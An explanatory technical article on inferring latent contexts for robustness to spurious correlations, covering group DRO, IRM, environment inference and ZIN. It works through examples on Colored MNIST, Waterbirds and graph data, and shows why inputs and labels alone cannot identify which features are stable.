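# Inferring latent contexts from data, and what mistaken inference does to worst-case performance

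## Latent contexts and worst-case performance

In machine learning, a latent context is an unrecorded variable that changes how inputs, labels or outcomes relate to one another. It may be the hospital where a medical scan was taken, the person who wrote a digit, or the landscape in an animal photograph. Training data often mix several contexts, and a model that does well on the mixture can fail badly in one of them. Researchers therefore try to infer the contexts from the data, during training or while the model is in use. If they infer the contexts incorrectly, the model may perform worst in the context where it needed to improve.

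A standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of landbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

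In Waterbirds, the background is the context. An *environment* is a context treated as a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one country. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. A *group* is a subset of examples on which researchers measure performance separately, often defined by one label and one attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background.

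An *invariant feature*, such as the shape of a cow, has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a *spurious feature*, such as the pasture, has a relation that changes between environments. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which environments are considered. If cows stood on pasture equally often in every environment, pasture would count as invariant, even though it has little to do with being a cow. Inputs and labels pooled from all the environments are not generally enough to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

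These terms fit together in a small formal model that *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) adopts from earlier work. Each example has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both either −1 or 1. A core feature is scattered around $y$, and a spurious feature is scattered around $a$ and then multiplied by a scale factor $\gamma$. In environment $e$, the attribute agrees with the label with probability $\kappa_e$. The paper sets this probability to 0.9 for training and 0.5 for testing, so the spurious feature predicts the label well in training but not at all in testing. Only this probability changes, so given $y$ and $a$, the features have the same distribution in both environments. Each environment is therefore a different mix of the same four groups, one for each combination of $y$ and $a$, which is why performance on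 each group is so informative about performance in an unseen environment.

### Average risk and worst-group risk

Write $f$ for the model, $\ell$ for the loss on one example, $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $\pi_g$ for the share of the data that belongs to that group. The risk in group $g$ is the expected loss there,

$$R_g(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

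The average risk weights the groups by their shares, and the worst-group risk takes the highest value:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_g \pi_g R_g(f), \qquad R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_g R_g(f).$$

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and a classifier errs on 2% of it, while the other group makes up 5% and the classifier errs on 40%. The average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, and the worst-group error is 40%. A second classifier that errs on 5% of each group has an average and worst-group error of 5%. Selecting the classifier with the lower average error means choosing the first, despite its much higher worst-group error.

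The worst-group error also bounds the average error when the mix of groups shifts. If the two groups became equally common, the first classifier's error would rise from 3.9% to 21%. No mix can push it above 40%, since an average of group errors never exceeds the largest of them. Sagawa and colleagues derive their training objective from this fact. They use prior knowledge to define the groups, which keeps the set of test conditions realistic. They also considered guarding against all distributions within some distance of the training data, but that can produce overly pessimistic models by preparing them for implausible test conditions. The bound covers only new mixes of the listed groups, so it does not apply to a bird on a city rooftop.

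### The data behind the benchmarks

Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST remain standard test beds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, uses all three. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes for the two photographic collections:

| Data set | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
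| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Sagawa and colleagues generated the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could balance the backgrounds within each class in the validation and test sets. This gives the rare groups enough images for a stable score. To compute average accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The background-only classifier would score 95% by this measure, compared with 50% on the raw test set.

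CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, each with 40 labeled attributes. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) gives its size as 202,599 images. In the usual task, the label is blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. Unlike the background in Waterbirds, gender alone is a poor classifier, since about three quarters of the women in the training set are not blond either. But 98% of the men are not blond, so a model can improve its overall accuracy by favoring "not blond" for male faces, which makes it less accurate on blond men. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The test set has 180 such images, so a single one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

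Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset, from MNIST, a collection of grayscale handwritten digits. They give each image a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final one. They color the image red or green according to the final label, but reverse the color with probability 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. The digit therefore indicates the final label 75% of the time in every environment, while the color does so 80% and 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. Later papers vary the recipe, so results reported on "Colored MNIST" are not always comparable. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests correlation strengths of 80:20, 90:10 and 95:5, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization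 Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions in which the color, not the digit, is the invariant feature.

### ERM, group DRO and IRM

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. It takes pairs of inputs and labels, pools them, and looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This objective does not include contexts, so ERM favors whatever predicts the label best in the pooled data. If the two training environments of Colored MNIST are equally large, a rule based on color errs on 15% of the pooled images and a rule based on the digit errs on 25%. ERM therefore favors color, which is the correct choice as long as the test data resemble the pool. The scale of a spurious feature can also make a model more likely to rely on it. Holstege and colleagues show that, among linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly,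 the one with the widest margin tends to rely on directions in which the data vary most, because small coefficients are enough there. A background that fills most of the image could have this kind of advantage over the shape of a beak.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) takes triplets: an input, a label and the group the example belongs to. It minimizes the highest of the average group losses,

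$$\min_f \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g} \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises the weight of a group whose loss is high, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the weight of the current example's group. Without group labels there are no group losses to compare, and the maximum has no meaning. The labels are necessary only in training; the finished model receives the input alone. Fixed weights, such as the inverse of group size, are simpler, but Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with a non-convex loss in which no fixed weighting leads to the model with the lowest worst-group risk.

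A large network can fit every training example, which brings both its average loss and its highest group loss near zero. It then nearly minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives, even if it fails on new examples from the small group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pair group DRO with strong regularization, either by heavily penalizing large parameters or by stopping training early. They also add a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with a constant $C$ that they tune, because small groups are more prone to overfitting.

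How the groups are defined matters as much as having them. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the color rule has a worst-case error of 20% and the digit rule 25%, so group DRO still selects the color rule. If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and color, the color rule errs on every example in two of them, while the digit rule errs on about 25% of each, so group DRO selects the digit rule. Both partitions describe the data accurately, but only the one by label and color isolates the examples on which the color rule fails.

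Invariant risk minimization (IRM) makes use of environments in another way. It takes data already divided by environment and looks for a representation $\Phi$, a transformation of the input into features, on top of which one and the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{for every } e.$$

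Here $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. Because this nested problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They multiply the model's output by a dummy factor fixed at 1 and measure how steeply the loss changes with that factor in each environment. The penalty is zero when a small rescaling of the output would not lower the loss in any environment. In Colored MNIST, predictions from color are correct 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no single scale gives the right confidence in both, and the penalty stays positive. Predictions from the digit are correct 75% of the time in both.

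IRM needs environment labels because its constraint compares environments. With a single pooled source, any feature satisfies the constraint as long as the classifier is optimal for the pool. Arjovsky and colleagues cite MNIST as an example of lost information. Its images came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers, which erased information about what was stable across writers. Splitting the pool at random does not recover this information, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can even create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find.

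### Inference during training and during use

The labels that group DRO and IRM require are often missing in practice. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, name cost and privacy among the reasons. They add that plentiful records may not help, because a medical image can come with a device number, a department and a hospital but no indication of which of these defines the relevant environments. The contexts then have to be inferred, which can happen at two points.

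When contexts are inferred during training, the aim is a robust model, and the examples' class labels are known. The result is a partition of the training data into inferred groups, which are assigned by an algorithm instead of an annotator. Creager and colleagues write the assignment as $q(e \mid x_i,y_i)$, the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$ given its input and label. For Waterbirds, a useful partition would separate birds on their usual background from birds on the opposite one. Group DRO, IRM or a similar method then uses the partition in place of the missing group labels, and the partition is usually not needed afterward. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, note that most such methods output only a class for a new image, not its latent group.

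During use, the aim is to adapt the model to new inputs or to choose an action, and the product is a posterior over contexts: the probability of each possible context given what has been observed. If the inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_t$ come independently from one context $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid x_1,\ldots,x_t) \propto P(c)\prod_{i=1}^t P(x_i \mid c).$$

New inputs normally come without labels, so some evidence available in training is missing. For example, a model cannot observe an image's Waterbirds group directly, because the group includes the bird type that the model is supposed to predict. Unlabeled inputs can still be informative. In Colored MNIST, the color matches the digit's preliminary label in 70% of images when the color-reversal probability is 0.1, and in 30% when it is 0.9. If these two contexts are equally likely beforehand and 3 of 10 new unlabeled images show a match,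 the posterior probability of the 0.9 context is about 97%. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) train a network to use earlier unlabeled inputs in a similar way, without an explicit posterior.

A posterior also keeps the uncertainty that a single best guess discards. Suppose there are two possible contexts, and one has 97% probability. One action has a loss of 1 in that context and 100 in the other, while a cautious action has a loss of 3 in both. The first action's expected loss is about 4, so the cautious action is better, even though it would be worse if the likelier context were certain.

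## Why inputs and labels alone do not identify the stable features

Inferring contexts from data can mean recovering the context label of each example, the distribution of inputs and labels within each context, or the features whose relation to the label is stable across contexts. Each of these is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. A model that must perform well in its worst context needs the stable features, but a method can recover the contexts quite well without determining which features are stable.

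### Context labels, distributions and stable features

In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. Someone who knows both distributions can see that the digit is the stable feature, but cannot reliably tell which environment a single image came from. If the environments are equally large, an image whose color matches its label comes from the 90% environment with probability 0.9/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 53%. An image whose color does not match comes from the 80% environment with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. Always guessing the more likely environment is correct for only 55% of the images, compared with 50% for random guessing.

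Pooling also hides the distributions within each context. Color agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images, but the same would be true if the environments had rates of 75% and 95%, or if there were only one environment with a rate of 85%. However, finding the stable feature does not always require knowing the contexts. An engineer who already knows that color is spurious can convert the images to grayscale.

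Even a correct grouping of the data identifies the stable features only if the environments differ in the right ways. If color agreed with the label in 80% of the images in both environments, color and digit would look equally stable. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) constructs several such cases, in which two different sets of features are invariant across two known environments. Adding a third environment leaves only one invariant set, and the paper's posterior over feature sets concentrates on it.

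*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) treats the problem more generally, representing features as directions in a vector space and looking for the subspace whose relation to the label does not change across environments. Its main condition is that every spurious direction shows up in some difference between environments. If the environments are too alike, recovering the stable subspace is statistically impossible. With fewer environments than the condition requires, recovery can still work when the spurious variation has few dimensions or a special structure.

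*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar requirements for regression. Leaving out a stable predictor must break the invariance, and adding a spurious predictor must create an association that differs between environments. The spurious predictors must also be unable to compensate exactly for a missing stable one.

### Two processes behind one distribution

All of these conditions concern environments that the learner can see. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) study the case where the environments differ enough but nobody recorded which environment each data point came from. Their example has two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label $Y$. In Colored MNIST, $X_1$ would be the shape of the digit and $X_2$ its color. There are two hidden environments of equal size, and two possible accounts of how the data arose.

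In the "shape world", the shape $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label $Y$ copies it with probability 0.75. The color $X_2$ then copies $Y$, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. This is the usual Colored MNIST, in which shape is invariant and color is spurious. In the "color world", $X_2$ is generated first, and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.85. $X_1$ then copies $Y$, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. Here color is invariant and shape is spurious.

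| | $X_1$ agrees with $Y$ | $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shape world, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape world, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Shape world, pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Color world, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Color world, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Color world, pooled | 75% | 85% |

The pooled rates are the same in both worlds. To show that the whole joint distribution is the same, it is enough to check how often the two features agree with the label together. In each world, the feature that comes last depends only on the label, so once the label is known, one feature carries no information about the other. This remains true after pooling, because only one of the two features changes between environments. The probabilities therefore multiply:

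$$
\begin{aligned}
P(X_1=Y,\ X_2=Y) &= 0.75\times 0.85 = 0.6375\\
P(X_1=Y,\ X_2\neq Y) &= 0.75\times 0.15 = 0.1125\\
P(X_1\neq Y,\ X_2=Y) &= 0.25\times 0.85 = 0.2125\\
P(X_1\neq Y,\ X_2\neq Y) &= 0.25\times 0.15 = 0.0375
\end{aligned}
$$

The four products add up to 1 and are identical in the two worlds. The two labels are also equally common in each world, so both worlds produce the same pairs of inputs and labels in the same proportions. More data does not help distinguish them, since a larger sample only improves the estimate of a distribution that the worlds share.

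The difference matters once the spurious feature's relationship to the label changes. Suppose the two agree only 10% of the time in a new environment. A classifier that follows $X_1$ then scores 75% in the shape world and 10% in the color world, while one that follows $X_2$ scores 10% and 85%. ERM would choose $X_2$ because it is correct on 85% of the pooled data. That choice works in the color world but fails badly in the shape world. Following each feature half the time, at random, does not help much either, since it scores 42.5% in the shape world and 47.5% in the color world, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

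If the environments were known, the agreement rates in the table would show which feature is stable, and Lin and colleagues note that IRM would select the correct one in each world. But a grouping made from the inputs and labels alone can make either feature look stable. Suppose an algorithm splits the pool by whether the color matches the label. Color then agrees with the label in 100% of one part and 0% of the other, while shape agrees in 75% of both, so shape looks invariant. If the algorithm instead splits by whether the shape matches the label, color agrees in 85% of both parts and looks invariant. Both splits are available in both worlds, and nothing in the data favors one over the other.

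### The general theorem

Such examples are not rare. Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the result to almost any pooled distribution. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features and $X_s$ the spurious ones, and let $P(X,Y)$ be the joint distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments. Apart from a technical condition, $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$, the theorem places no restriction on this distribution. It states that there is another division of the features, into $X'_v$ and $X'_s$, with two properties:

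- The new invariant set $X'_v$ differs from $X_v$ and includes at least part of what used to be spurious.
- Together with some noise variables, $X'_v$ and $X'_s$ generate the same $P(X,Y)$.

In this theorem, Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as the invariant features, because the label's dependence on these causes stays the same under any intervention on other variables.

The proof swaps the roles of the features and then rebuilds the data in the new order. In the simplest case, $X_v$ is a single number. Set $X'_v = X_s$, so that the formerly spurious features now come first. Next, generate a label from them. If $F_{Y\mid X_s}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the label given $X_s$, and $\eta_1$ is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

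$$Y' = F^{-1}_{Y\mid X_s}(\eta_1)$$

has the same distribution given $X_s$ as the original label. This is the standard way to turn uniform random numbers into draws from any chosen distribution. A second uniform number, $\eta_2$, generates the remaining feature in the same way:

$$X'_s = F^{-1}_{X_v\mid Y,X_s}(\eta_2).$$

By the product rule, the rebuilt variables have the joint distribution

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s) = P(X_v,X_s,Y),$$

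which is the distribution of the original data. If the input is a scrambled version of the features, such as an image, a new scrambling function that undoes the swap produces the same input. When there are several invariant features, the proof moves only one of them to the spurious side.

This recipe turns the shape world into the color world. When the color is 0, the label is 0 with probability 0.85, so a uniform random number between 0 and 1 gives the label 0 if it is at most 0.85 and 1 otherwise. The shape is then drawn to match the label with probability 0.75. The proof reconstructs only the pooled data, so it does not determine how the new spurious feature varies between environments. Any variation that averages to the pooled rate works, such as the rates of 80% and 70% in the color world.

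Theorem 1 shows that the stable features cannot be identified from $P(X,Y)$ alone. An algorithm can still succeed on some datasets, as one that always prefers shape will in the shape world. The theorem also does not rule out identification under added assumptions. Its construction allows any function and any noise distribution, so an assumption that restricts either could exclude the swapped process. Another approach, which Lin and colleagues take, is to record something besides inputs and labels, such as the time or place of each example.

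Methods that work without environment labels rely on added assumptions, which often go unstated. Lin and colleagues point to Creager and colleagues' environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which infers environments from the errors of an ERM model. EIIL works only if that model relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature. Other methods cluster the data on the assumption that spurious features differ more between clusters than causal features do.

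*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) explains when the assumption about ERM is reasonable. It analyzes a simplified model of the data, using a standard approximation to the training of very wide neural networks. In this setting, the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training if the spurious feature is frequent and is the stronger of the two. An early model's mistakes are then quite informative about the spurious feature. But this condition is itself a claim about which feature is spurious, and it is false in the color world, where the stable feature is the stronger predictor.

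### The test on Colored MNIST and MCOLOR

Lin and colleagues built both worlds as image datasets. The shape world is Colored MNIST. The color world is a reversed version they made, called MCOLOR, in which the label follows the color and the digit's shape is spuriously correlated with the label. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

The researchers compared four methods. ERM, EIIL and learning from failure (LfF) received no environment labels, while IRM received the true environments. LfF trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that a first, biased model gets wrong. As a reference, they also trained an ERM model on the invariant feature alone.

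| Method | True environments given | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature only | No | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

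The test accuracies are close to what the two-feature example predicts. ERM mostly follows color and scores 14.5% on Colored MNIST and 80.1% on MCOLOR. EIIL mostly follows shape and scores 67.2% and 17.8%. The MCOLOR result shows that EIIL relies on the weaker predictor. That happens to be the right choice on Colored MNIST, the standard benchmark, so EIIL matches IRM there without using any environment labels. Averaged over the two datasets, EIIL scores 42.5% and ERM 47.3%.

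The training accuracies of ERM and LfF differ by only 0.1 percentage points between the datasets, and EIIL's by 1.5 points, although the test accuracies differ by about 50 points or more. Nobody could tell from these training results which dataset the method had received. In contrast, IRM's training accuracy is 71.4% on one dataset and 84.9% on the other, because the environment labels lead it to a different feature in each.

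We know that a digit's shape matters, rather than its color, because we know what the task is for, and that knowledge comes from outside the data. If the task were to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, color would be the sensible choice. The experiment is small and artificial, and it does not show how often real data resemble the color world. It does show that success on Colored MNIST alone is weak evidence that a method can find stable features in general.

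### The same problem in graphs

Many kinds of data are graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are links. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that look for an invariant subgraph, a part of the graph whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In drug discovery, the invariant subgraph might be a functional group, a small set of atoms with a characteristic chemical effect, while the molecule's larger scaffold might be spurious.

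Their simplest model, the two-piece graph, combines one invariant and one spurious piece. Each piece normally matches the label, but the invariant piece fails to match with probability $\alpha$ and the spurious piece with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. Each environment is described by its pair of error rates, $(\alpha,\beta_e)$. Chen and colleagues consider the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). The invariant piece can be identified when the two environments are kept separate, because only its error rate stays at 0.2. Mixing them in equal parts gives (0.2, 0.2), and swapping the pieces then leaves the distribution unchanged. The environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2), in which the other piece is invariant, produce the same mixture. An algorithm given only the graphs and labels must therefore fail in one of the two cases.

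To avoid this problem, some graph methods generate new environments instead of inferring the old ones. They split each graph into an estimated invariant part and an estimated spurious part, then attach the invariant part of one graph to the spurious part of another and keep the first graph's label. This breaks the spurious correlation if the split is right. Chen and colleagues show what happens if the split is reversed. They start from the environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), where the first number is the error rate of the truly invariant part and the second is that of the truly spurious part. The new environment is (0.5, 0.15). The invariant part now matches the label only half the time, which is no better than chance, while the spurious part keeps its average error rate of 15%, so the generated data reinforce the original mistake.

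Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions under which learning should be feasible. *Variation sufficiency* requires every spurious subgraph's relation to the label to differ between at least two training environments, while the invariant subgraph's relation stays the same. Without this, even knowing the environment labels would not be enough to separate the two. *Variation consistency* requires the same part, invariant or spurious, to be more strongly associated with the label in every training environment. This excludes the (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) example, in which the spurious part is the stronger predictor in one environment and the weaker in the other.

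The numbers in the counterexample of Lin and colleagues do not support the paper's claim that variation consistency also resolves it. In the shape world, the spurious feature is the stronger predictor in both environments (80% and 90%, against 75%). In the color world, the stable feature is the stronger predictor in both (85%, against 80% and 70%). Each world satisfies both assumptions, yet their pooled data are identical. To choose between the worlds, a researcher has to know whether the stable feature is the weaker predictor, which would make it $X_1$, or the stronger one, which would make it $X_2$.

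How strongly a feature is associated with the label does not show whether the feature is stable. *FiLoRA* (2026), a paper on controlling which features a model relies on, ranks groups of features by their mutual information with the label, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Several of the highest-ranked groups are mainly spurious, and the spurious features alone separate the labels about as well as the core features alone.

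### How environment inference compared with ERM on graphs

Chen and colleagues tested their method, GALA, and existing methods on two-piece graphs with three classes. They varied the strength of the invariant and spurious correlations, and removed the spurious correlation from the test data. MoleOOD and GIL are graph methods that infer environment labels, and EIIL is the general method from the MCOLOR experiment. The two ERM baselines are a plain graph network and XGNN, which selects a subgraph and then classifies it. The column headings below give the strength of each correlation.

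| Method | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.7 | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Invariant 0.7, spurious 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, plain network | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% | 61.8% |
| ERM, XGNN | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% | 64.6% |
| EIIL | 77.0% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 60.6% |
| MoleOOD | 49.9% | 49.9% | 38.5% | 34.8% | 43.3% |
| GIL | 83.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 40.1% | 64.5% |
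| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% | 79.2% |

The methods that infer environments gained little or nothing from doing so. MoleOOD did much worse than either baseline, and its lowest score, 34.8%, was close to the 33% expected from guessing. EIIL was slightly below plain ERM on average. GIL beat plain ERM by about 3 points, but XGNN matched GIL without inferring environments, so the network design may explain the gain. MoleOOD, EIIL and GIL all did poorly when the spurious correlation was the stronger one, which is when environment labels would have been most useful.

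Results on eight more realistic datasets were similar. Six concern how strongly molecules bind to drug targets, one is a graph version of Colored MNIST, and one contains sentences labeled by sentiment. EIIL and GIL each scored higher than plain ERM on three of the eight, and MoleOOD did on two, often by less than the variation between training runs. All three had a lower average score than ERM.

GALA beat plain ERM on all eight, and it was the only method in the table above to do well when the spurious correlation dominated. It trains an assistant model by ERM, separates the training graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and looks for the subgraph that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two sets. Besides sufficiency and consistency, the proof that this finds the invariant subgraph requires that, given the label, the most predictive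 spurious subgraphs in the two sets share no information. Whether a split meets this condition depends on which feature the assistant has learned, and its training data would be the same in the shape world and the color world.

GALA's results do not contradict the impossibility result, because the experiments used more than the pooled training data. For the two-piece graphs, the researchers chose models using validation data in which the spurious correlation was weaker than in training. In the graph version of Colored MNIST, the validation images had the same reversed colors as the test images. GALA's largest gain over ERM was on this dataset, where it scored 68.9% to ERM's 21.6%. On the other seven datasets, its average lead was about 2 points.

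## Information that makes the contexts recoverable

Inputs and labels alone cannot distinguish the shape world from the color world, but a date on each image may be enough. Suppose all images from environment 1 are dated before June and all images from environment 2 are dated after it. Splitting the images by date then recovers the environments, and only the stable feature agrees with the label equally often in both. The date is an *auxiliary variable*, extra information recorded with each example that may reveal its context.

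Other information can also make the contexts recoverable, such as knowing that a batch of scans came from one hospital, or the order in which a sensor took its readings. Each kind of information requires its own assumptions, and with most kinds we can recover the contexts only up to *label swapping*, meaning that the data determine the contexts but not which one to call the first. This ambiguity does not affect worst-case performance, because the highest risk across the contexts is the same however we number them.

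### Splitting the data by an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues use an auxiliary variable $Z$ in a method called ZIN, which learns the environments and the predictor together. A function $\rho$ takes $Z$ and returns $K$ weights that sum to 1. The weight $\rho^{(k)}(z_i)$ is the share of example $i$ that goes to environment $k$, and the loss in that environment is

$$R_k(w,\Phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \rho^{(k)}(z_i)\,\ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)),y_i\big).$$

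As in IRM, $\Phi$ extracts features and $w$ is one classifier for all environments. ZIN also trains a separate classifier $w_k$ for each environment, and solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\ldots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\big[R_k(w,\Phi)-R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big],$$

where $R$ is the ordinary average loss. The bracket is the amount by which a specialist classifier would improve on the shared one in environment $k$. The sum of these amounts is the invariance penalty. Training chooses the predictor to make the whole expression small and the split to make the penalty large, so a feature is safe only if no split by $Z$ makes its relation to the label look unstable. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, the experiments use two stages. They first train an ERM predictor while looking for the split that exposes it most, then fix the split and train the invariant predictor.

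The dated images show how the penalty works. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the conditional entropy, the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$. In the shape world, where color's agreement with the label rises from 80% to 90% in June, the losses in bits are:

| Features used | One classifier for all images | One classifier per period | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
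| Shape | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Color | 0.610 | 0.595 | 0.0144 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.499 | 0.0123 |

Shape has no penalty but the highest loss. It beats the combination of both features only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 24, because its loss is 0.300 higher and its penalty only 0.0123 lower. This threshold rises as the change between periods gets weaker.

### ZIN's two conditions

Whether this works depends on $Z$. The first condition is that once the invariant features $X_v$ are known, no split by $Z$ helps to predict the label:

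$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho.$$

The second is that every spurious feature $X_s^k$ gives itself away under at least one split. For each of them there must be some $\rho$ and some constant $C>0$ such that

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C.$$

Lin and colleagues prove that under these conditions there is a range of $\lambda$ for which ZIN selects exactly the invariant features. The proof also assumes that the classifier is flexible enough, that each feature has some information about the label that the others lack, and that adding a feature to a spurious one does not reduce the penalty to zero. (In the table, adding shape to color reduces the penalty but leaves most of it.) The theorem covers selecting features from a list, and a second result covers linear mixtures of features. There is no such guarantee for the nonlinear networks that process images.

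Both conditions are also necessary. If the annotators had become more careful in June, shape would agree with the label more often afterward, and the first condition would fail. ZIN would then penalize shape as well and drop an invariant feature. If the color correlation had been the same before and after June, the second condition would fail. ZIN would then keep color, because it would improve the predictions without being penalized.

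A split computed from the inputs and labels breaks the first condition, because the environment assignment contains information about the label. For example, if the data are split by whether shape matches the label, shape determines the label within each part. The conditional entropy falls from 0.811 to 0, so shape receives a penalty of 0.811, more than 50 times color's penalty under the split at June. Lin and colleagues prove the general version for any split that encodes the label, the pair $(X,Y)$, or the index of each training example. The last case includes EIIL, which learns a separate assignment for every example.

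The researchers checked these predictions on synthetic data with two spatial coordinates. The invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time everywhere, while the spurious correlation changes only along the second coordinate. They gave the splitting function different inputs and tested the resulting models in four environments.

| Input to the splitting function | First condition | Second condition | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
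|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Holds | Holds | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | Holds | Holds | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | Holds | Fails | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| $X$ | Fails | Holds | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| $X$ and $Y$ | Fails | Holds | 71.1% | 58.9% |

ERM's worst accuracy in this setting is 16.6%, so the first coordinate is about as useful as no auxiliary variable. With $X$ and $Y$, ZIN does about as well as EIIL, which scores 58.7%.

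### Results with time, place and facial attributes

In the main synthetic experiment, $Z$ is time. The label agrees with the invariant feature with probability $p_v=0.9$ throughout. It agrees with the spurious feature with probability $p_s=0.999$ in the first half of the period and 0.7 in the second half. Across the four test environments, $p_s$ ranges from 0.999 to 0.1. ZIN's accuracy in the worst of them is 85.4%, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. IRM, which receives the true environments, scores 85.5%.

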